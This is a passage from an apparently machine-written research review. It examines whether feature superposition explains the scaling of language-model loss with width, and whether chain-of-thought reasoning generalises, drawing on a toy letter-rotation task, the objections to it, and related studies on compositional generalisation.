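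They also inferred an exponent for Chinchilla, a series of models that DeepMind trained to measure how loss depends on model size and data. The number of parameters in these models grows as d^2.52, and the loss falls as the number of parameters to the power −0.35, so the exponent is 2.52 × 0.35 = 0.88 ± 0.06. Both estimates are close to 1 but below it by about twice their stated uncertainty.

This result matters for one-hot assumptions because a theory that gives each represented token its own direction describes weak superposition. In such a theory, extra width helps only by letting the model represent more tokens, so the benefit depends on how common those additional tokens are. With α near 1, the predicted exponent is close to zero, far below the measured values. Liu and colleagues note that earlier theories of scaling implicitly assumed weak superposition.

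### Other explanations for the exponent

A matching exponent does not show that overlap causes the loss. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the measurements support one interpretation of the output layer but do not identify what makes the loss scale in the network as a whole. It also uses a stricter definition of superposition, under which overlapping directions count only if a decoder of a specified kind can recover each feature to a specified accuracy. A non-zero token vector does not show that this recovery is possible.

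Other mechanisms can produce the same exponent. Liu and colleagues cite a theory in which many parts of a network do the same job with independent errors. Averaging d such errors divides the expected squared error by d, even if no features overlap. Liu and colleagues think this theory applies mainly to networks with more parameters than the task requires.

The mapping from tokens to features also leaves out most of the network. When Liu and colleagues argue that the law carries over to language models, they assume that the final internal vector points exactly at the right token. The transformer layers have to produce that vector, and the toy model has no such layers. Wider language models usually have more layers too, so a fit to width alone also includes the benefit of depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the combined exponent would still be near 1 if the two sources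 of loss shrink at similar rates.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, try to separate the two with the formula

L = c₁/t^(1/3) + c₂/d + c₃/ℓ + L₀,

where t is training time and ℓ is the number of layers. In their main fits, they fixed the exponents in advance and adjusted only the coefficients. The formula fits the Chinchilla results well, but they consider the evidence on width and depth from Pythia less conclusive because those models cover a limited range of sizes. In another family, Farseer, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so no fit can tell their effects apart. For models with the best shape and the best balance between size and data, the formula attributes half of the avoidable loss to limited training, a third to width and a sixth to depth. Even if the law is correct, then, overlap would account for only about a third of the loss that scaling can remove.

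Models with the same number of parameters reach nearly the same loss over a wide range of shapes, which would be hard to explain if width alone mattered. Doubling the width and cutting the number of layers to a quarter keeps the number of parameters roughly the same, but a pure 1/d law predicts that this would halve the avoidable loss. The formula with a depth term can explain the similar losses if the two shapes lie on either side of the best one, because the benefit of the extra width then roughly cancels the harm from having fewer layers.

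*On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* (Katta, 2024) draws a different conclusion from such pairs of models. The wider model has half as many neurons in total, so if both models learn the same features, it must represent twice as many per neuron. That would require the features to be rarer, but both models learned from the same data. Katta argues that either superposition is not a complete account of how models represent features, or the two models learn different features.

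Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, note that the toy model's table of overlaps does not directly describe a deep network's behaviour. They trained small language models in 152 shapes and measured how strongly each model's output responds to small changes in its input. This measure depends on both overlap across all the layers and the overall size of the response. Among models of equal size, its correlation with the loss was 0.95 or higher for sizes of at least 10 million parameters, but slightly negative at two smaller sizes. The result is consistent with a role for overlap throughout the network, but it is a correlation, and the largest models had only 50 million parameters.

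Shi and colleagues propose testing this more directly by changing the width or the feature statistics and checking whether the measured interference predicts how the loss changes.

### How close to orthogonal the token vectors are

The overlap measurements are weaker evidence for the law than the loss measurements. Liu and colleagues report that the average squared overlap in the output layer roughly followed 1/d, but they did not fit a line because the data were so noisy.

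*A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors* (Luisto, 2025) reports cosine similarities for GPT-2 that suggest one reason for the noise. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so these similarities describe the vectors that the law is about. Each of the last two columns of the table shows a quantity multiplied by d, which would be the same for both models if the quantity fell as 1/d.

| Model | Width | Mean overlap | Standard deviation | Mean squared overlap × d | Variance × d |
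|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.270 | 0.054 | 58 | 2.2 |
| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 0.309 | 0.047 | 100 | 2.3 |

The mean squared overlap, the quantity Liu and colleagues measured, is 58 to 100 times the value for random vectors and is higher in the wider model. But the variance of the overlaps falls almost exactly as 1/d. A component shared by all the vectors would explain the difference, and it would not affect the softmax output. The overlaps that can affect predictions may therefore follow the 1/d law even where the mean squared overlap does not, though two models are too few to establish this.

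The table compares Guha's measurements of input embeddings across the whole Qwen2.5 family. The threshold is again the mean overlap plus two standard deviations, and the last column gives the threshold expected for random vectors, 2/√d.

| Qwen2.5 model | Width | Threshold | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 0.360 | 0.067 |
| 1.5B | 1,536 | 0.260 | 0.051 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 0.210 | 0.044 |
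| 7B | 3,584 | 0.075 | 0.033 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 0.053 | 0.028 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 0.056 | 0.028 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 0.061 | 0.022 |

The threshold does not follow a smooth law. It drops by almost two thirds between the 3B model, which Guha places in the crowded group, and the 7B model, which Guha places in the nearly orthogonal group. It then rises slightly from 14B to 72B, although the width grows by 60 per cent. These figures do not test the law directly, because many models have separate input and output matrices. In several such models, Guha found that a token's input and output vectors were nearly orthogonal.

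### Overlaps that carry meaning

In the toy model, every overlap is a source of error, but in a language model some overlaps reflect real relations between words. Liu and colleagues give the example of "cats" and "dogs". Both can follow "I like", so training on such sentences tends to bring their output vectors closer together.

*Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) tracks this process through 339 checkpoints of Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B. At each checkpoint, Papadimitriou and Prince compared the distances between word embeddings with people's ratings of word similarity and with grammatical categories such as part of speech. Agreement with most of these measures peaked or levelled off by about 15 per cent through training. Output embeddings behaved similarly.

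The embeddings kept changing after that. In Pythia, the words that moved closest together late in training were mostly rare technical nouns and their plurals. Distances between the final embeddings had a correlation of 0.56 with ratings of similarity, as between "car" and "truck", but only 0.21 with ratings of relatedness, as between "car" and "road".

Word frequency affected how much of the random starting arrangement remained. Papadimitriou and Prince divided the 1,000 most common words into ten groups by frequency. For the top 100, the final distances had no correlation with the initial ones, but most of the other groups showed some correlation. Proofs that assume fixed random embeddings may therefore describe less common words somewhat better than very common ones. All 1,000 words are common relative to a 50,000-token vocabulary, so rare tokens, which this experiment did not cover, may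 keep more of the starting arrangement.

One-hot vectors are a fair idealisation when a wide model tells unrelated tokens apart one at a time. In Llama 3.1 405B, Guha's threshold is 0.048, so a token's vector has an overlap of 1 with itself and less than 0.05 with nearly all the others. A mechanism that looks up a single token would work almost as well with these vectors as with one-hot ones. The idealisation is much worse for related words, whose overlaps contain part of what the model has learned. It also cannot explain the measured effect of width on loss, because orthogonal tokens do not interfere, so width could affect loss only by limiting how many tokens the model represents.

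## Chain-of-thought reasoning judged from a 26-letter alphabet

Researchers sometimes draw conclusions about language models from a toy model's behaviour alone, without comparing mechanisms or fitting a law. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (Zhao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this for chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. The first version appeared in August 2025, and a later revision added much larger models. Both versions call such reasoning "a brittle mirage" that reproduces patterns from the training data and fails when a question departs from them.

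### Rotating and shifting four letters

Each question consists of four letters followed by codes for the operations to apply. A rotation replaces every letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so A becomes N and N becomes A. A shift moves the first letter to the end. Given KING and the codes for a rotation and then a shift, the model should write the intermediate result XVAT and the code for the remaining shift, and then answer VATX.

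In the first version, Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with a width of 32 from scratch on some pairs of operations and tested it on others. They counted an output as correct only if every token matched.

| Trained on | Tested on | Intermediate step | Answer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rotate, rotate | rotate, rotate | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| the other three pairs | rotate, rotate | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
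| the other three pairs | shift, shift | 100% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| rotate, shift | shift, rotate | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| shift, shift | rotate, rotate | – | – | 0% |

The second and third rows test new combinations of known operations, and the last row tests an operation the model has never seen. Fine-tuning on a small amount of the missing data quickly fixed the failures. The amount was about 0.015 per cent, or about 69 examples if that is a share of all 456,976 four-letter strings. Zhao and colleagues regard the fix as a patch that slightly widens the range of familiar questions, not as evidence that the model has learned to reason.

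Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and models trained on two-step chains failed on chains of one or three steps. Models trained on the letters A to M failed on N to Z. Someone who knows the alphabet can apply rotation as a single rule, but a model trained from scratch has to learn 26 separate replacements, so learning that A becomes N does not tell it what N becomes.

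### What two operations can teach

The errors in the second row follow a pattern. On AAAD, for example, the model correctly rotated the letters to NNNQ, but then shifted them to NNQN instead of rotating them back to AAAD. In its training data, a rotation in the first step was always followed by a shift. Two different rules for the second step therefore fit everything the model had seen:

| Codes | Obey the second code | Always shift after a rotation, otherwise obey the code |
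|---|---|---|
| rotate, shift | shift | shift |
| shift, rotate | rotate | rotate |
| shift, shift | shift | shift |
| rotate, rotate (not in training) | rotate | shift |

The model's score suggests that it followed the second rule almost every time. Rotating and shifting give the same result for exactly 26 four-letter strings, such as ANAN, which becomes NANA either way, so the wrong rule still gives the right answer on those strings. They make up 0.006 per cent of all four-letter strings, which rounds to the reported 0.01 per cent. The revision also attributes the few correct answers in a related test to such coincidences.

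The fourth row has a similar explanation. A rotation and a shift give the same result in either order. Shifting KING gives INGK, and rotating that gives VATX again. A model that always rotates first therefore gets the right answer when asked to shift first, but its intermediate step is wrong. Zhao and colleagues point this out and treat it as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

Chains of these two operations, however long, can produce only eight distinct functions: zero to three shifts, with or without a rotation. This is because two rotations cancel out, as do four shifts of a four-letter string. There are only four possible two-step chains, so holding one out leaves three to learn from.

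No finite set of examples can rule out every exception, but more variety makes a general rule easier to learn than a list of special cases. If rotation were followed by five different operations in training, "always shift after a rotation" would no longer fit. Longer chains would also help, since two operations can form 64 six-step sequences. With only two operations and two-step chains, the rule a model learns depends almost entirely on its built-in biases. The failure shows that this kind of model tends to learn the wrong rule in this situation. It does not show that the model is unable to learn to compose operations.

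### Objections to the first version

The blogger Sean Goedecke, in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, objects that the task is computation, not reasoning. There is only one way to get from KING to VATX, so the model never has to choose between approaches, notice a mistake or start again. Reasoning models, language models trained to write long chains of thought, do these things constantly, using words such as "wait" to mark a change of direction. Goedecke also argues that such reasoning depends on natural language, which the toy task lacks.

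This objection limits what success on the task would show more than what failure shows. A model that cannot apply two familiar operations in a new order has a problem whether or not the task counts as reasoning. But the objection weakens conclusions about chain-of-thought reasoning in general, because the task leaves out the search and self-correction that may make such reasoning useful.

Another objection is that the model is too small. Goedecke says it has about 600,000 parameters and doubts that the results would carry over to models with 1, 10 or 100 billion. The revision lists 68,000 parameters for a model with the same number of layers, heads and dimensions. Part of the difference may come from what each count includes. The first version specified a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens, almost all unused, and their embeddings would add another 320,000 parameters.

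Finally, Goedecke complains that the paper compares models with an ideal reasoner rather than with people, who also rely on templates and do badly outside their own fields. For a fair comparison, people would have to see the same examples with meaningless codes, since anyone told the two rules in English could apply them in any order.

### Larger models on the same letters

The revision addresses the size objection directly. Zhao and colleagues trained GPT-style and Llama-style models from scratch with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and tested them on new operations, lengths and formats. Larger models did better on small departures from the training data, such as new combinations or slightly different numbers of steps, but performance still collapsed on larger ones. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two pretrained models on the task:

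| Test | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained combinations | 100% | 100% |
| New combinations of known operations | 8.52% | 0.01% |
| Partly or wholly new operations | 0% | 0% |
| One step instead of two | 0% | 0% |
| Three steps instead of two | 0% | 0.26% |
| 5 per cent noise in the question | 32.3% | 10.0% |

On this task, Goedecke's expectation that the failures would not appear in models of 1 or 10 billion parameters was wrong. But a larger model trained on the same three pairs still has no evidence about the fourth, so increasing the number of parameters tests whether limited capacity caused the failures, not whether narrow training did. The pretrained models have large vocabularies, but the fine-tuning task uses only the same letters and a few codes.

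The fine-tuning also ran for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, or about 3.1 million examples, nearly seven times the number of possible four-letter strings. With that much training, even a capable model may learn to always produce the same two-step pattern. The results therefore describe what these models do after intensive training on a narrow task, which may differ from how they would handle the same question explained in English.

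The revision adds a third operation, which gives a different result depending on whether it comes before or after a shift. Models trained on three of the four pairs of this operation and the shift got 7 or 9 per cent of examples of the remaining pair completely right, depending on the pair. Models trained on one order got none right in the other. These tests rule out the shortcut that interchangeable operations allowed. But each model again learned from pairs of only two operations, so the tests don't show whether greater variety would help.

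The mathematical argument doesn't settle the matter either. The revision proves that

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × Δ + a sampling term,

where B is the largest possible loss and Δ measures how much the training and test data differ, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When the test consists only of combinations missing from training, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B. Since no loss can exceed B, the bound holds whether the model gets everything right or everything wrong. The first version has a further theorem in which accuracy falls exponentially as questions become more novel. Its proof assumes that each kind of novelty multiplies the chance of success by a factor below 1, so the decline is built into the assumptions.

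### More operations, with as few symbols or fewer

Other experiments with small alphabets have had very different results. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, used the same 26 letters but six operations, each a different random table of letter replacements. Their transformers had three layers, a width of 120 and roughly half a million parameters. They trained the models on 80 per cent of the possible sequences of a given length, from two to six operations, and tested them on the rest.

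Models that wrote out every intermediate result were nearly perfect on the new sequences, while models trained to give only the final answer got none right. Pruthi and colleagues checked that no two sequences computed the same function, so the successful models could not have relied on the kind of coincidence that helped with rotations and shifts. With operations such as sorting and removing consonants, where many sequences do compute the same function, even models trained on written steps sometimes gave a correct answer after incorrect steps.

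*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) used an even smaller alphabet of ten symbols. Like rotation and shift, its operations either replaced symbols or rearranged positions. Each of the five places in a chain had four possible operations plus the option of doing nothing, which gives 5⁵ = 3,125 chains with every operation in its usual place and about 4 million others. Transformers trained on a small share of these chains generalised to very many others, and did so better when they wrote out intermediate results. When the training data always presented operations in a certain order, the models failed on some other orders.

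Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, went down to six symbols with five operations, such as reversing a sequence or removing duplicates. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model, on about 1,660 three-step examples and then tested it on longer chains:

| Steps in the test | With written steps | Answer only |
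|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 30.2% |
| 7 | 88.9% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 5.1% |

The model handled chains three times as long as any in its fine-tuning data, though less reliably. Its nine-step accuracy was below the 98 per cent expected if every step were as reliable as in the three-step test, so length adds some difficulty of its own. In another experiment, Liang and colleagues left one operation out of the multi-step examples and showed it only in single-step ones. The model still solved between 67 and 87 per cent of nine-step chains, depending on the operation.

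These studies show that a small alphabet does not prevent composition, even in a model of about half a million parameters. A lack of variety in the training tasks is a more likely cause of the failure, which fits Li and Webb's finding that more rules can make up for fewer tokens. The studies are not controlled tests of variety, however, because they differ from Zhao and colleagues' in more than the number of operations, including training data, format and, for Liang and colleagues, pretraining.

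Liang and colleagues also explain why written steps help. They prove that the expected loss on a whole chain is at most a constant times the sum of the expected losses on its steps, and that the constant does not grow with the number of steps. A model will therefore do well on a new chain if every step is familiar and it does each one well. If the test steps differ from the training steps, the bound gains an extra term for each step.

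Whether a step is familiar to a model depends on the model's input. In Liang and colleagues' format, each written step restates the current string and the remaining operations, so a step looks much the same wherever it occurs. Without this restatement, average accuracy on seven-step chains fell from 85 to 68 per cent. In the rotation task, the input also showed which operation came first, and the model learned to determine the second operation from the first.

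### Training by reward

Zhao and colleagues used only next-token training, but developers also train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Yuan, Chen and colleagues found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) that this can make a large difference. Their language models could already perform individual operations on strings. Reinforcement learning taught them to combine these operations in new ways, including in longer chains than those in training. Next-token training on the same data did not.

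*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a less favourable result on arithmetic problems in a finite field. Reinforcement learning improved performance on problems with three to five parts only if earlier training had included some two-part problems; being able to solve the parts separately was not enough. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found gains from reinforcement learning at several depths of composition, using string operations like those of Yuan and colleagues. The two papers leave open how much practice at composition a model needs before reinforcement learning, but these results make it risky to predict the behaviour of reasoning models from next-token training alone.

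### What reasoning models did in late 2026

Anyone who concludes that chain-of-thought reasoning merely reproduces familiar patterns also has to explain what reasoning models have since achieved. According to the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's "The Exponential Time Refutation", from October 2026, an OpenAI system that month refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. A computer checked the proof step by step in the language Lean. Anthropic reported the same month, in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT", that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm of a separate refutation with no human input. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, in "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis". Levent Alpöge, a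 mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with Claude, according to Understanding AI's article "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", published that month.

Nobody had proved these results before, so the models cannot have copied the proofs from their training data. This refutes the claim that such models cannot reach new results. It also shows that the failure on four-letter strings is not a general limit, since a long proof requires combining many steps in an order that was not in the training data.

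The proofs are much weaker evidence about reliability. A proof checker rejects invalid attempts, so a system can fail many times and still succeed, whereas every failure counts in the letter task. The individual steps may also have resembled ones in the very large body of mathematics the system was trained on. The proofs don't show how much the written reasoning contributed compared with computation inside the model.

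The narrower claim, that performance depends on what training covers, has good support. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, even models that wrote out their steps became steadily less accurate as operations appeared in positions different from those in training. They also did well only on chains close in length to those in training, as Zhao and colleagues would predict.

Pretrained models show some evidence of this too. Pruthi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict the output of short programs. Its accuracy on new programs rose substantially when the fine-tuning data contained other programs that did the same job, but barely rose otherwise. They caution that real programs differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. *COGITAO* (2025) found that o3 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since replaced by newer models, did much worse on new combinations of visual transformations than on familiar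 ones.

This narrower claim is hard to turn into a prediction about large language models. Anyone can list the pairs of operations missing from the letter task's training data, but outsiders cannot do this for a commercial model, and it is easy to label a question unfamiliar only after the model has failed on it. A useful test would have to specify in advance which combinations are missing and how much accuracy should fall.
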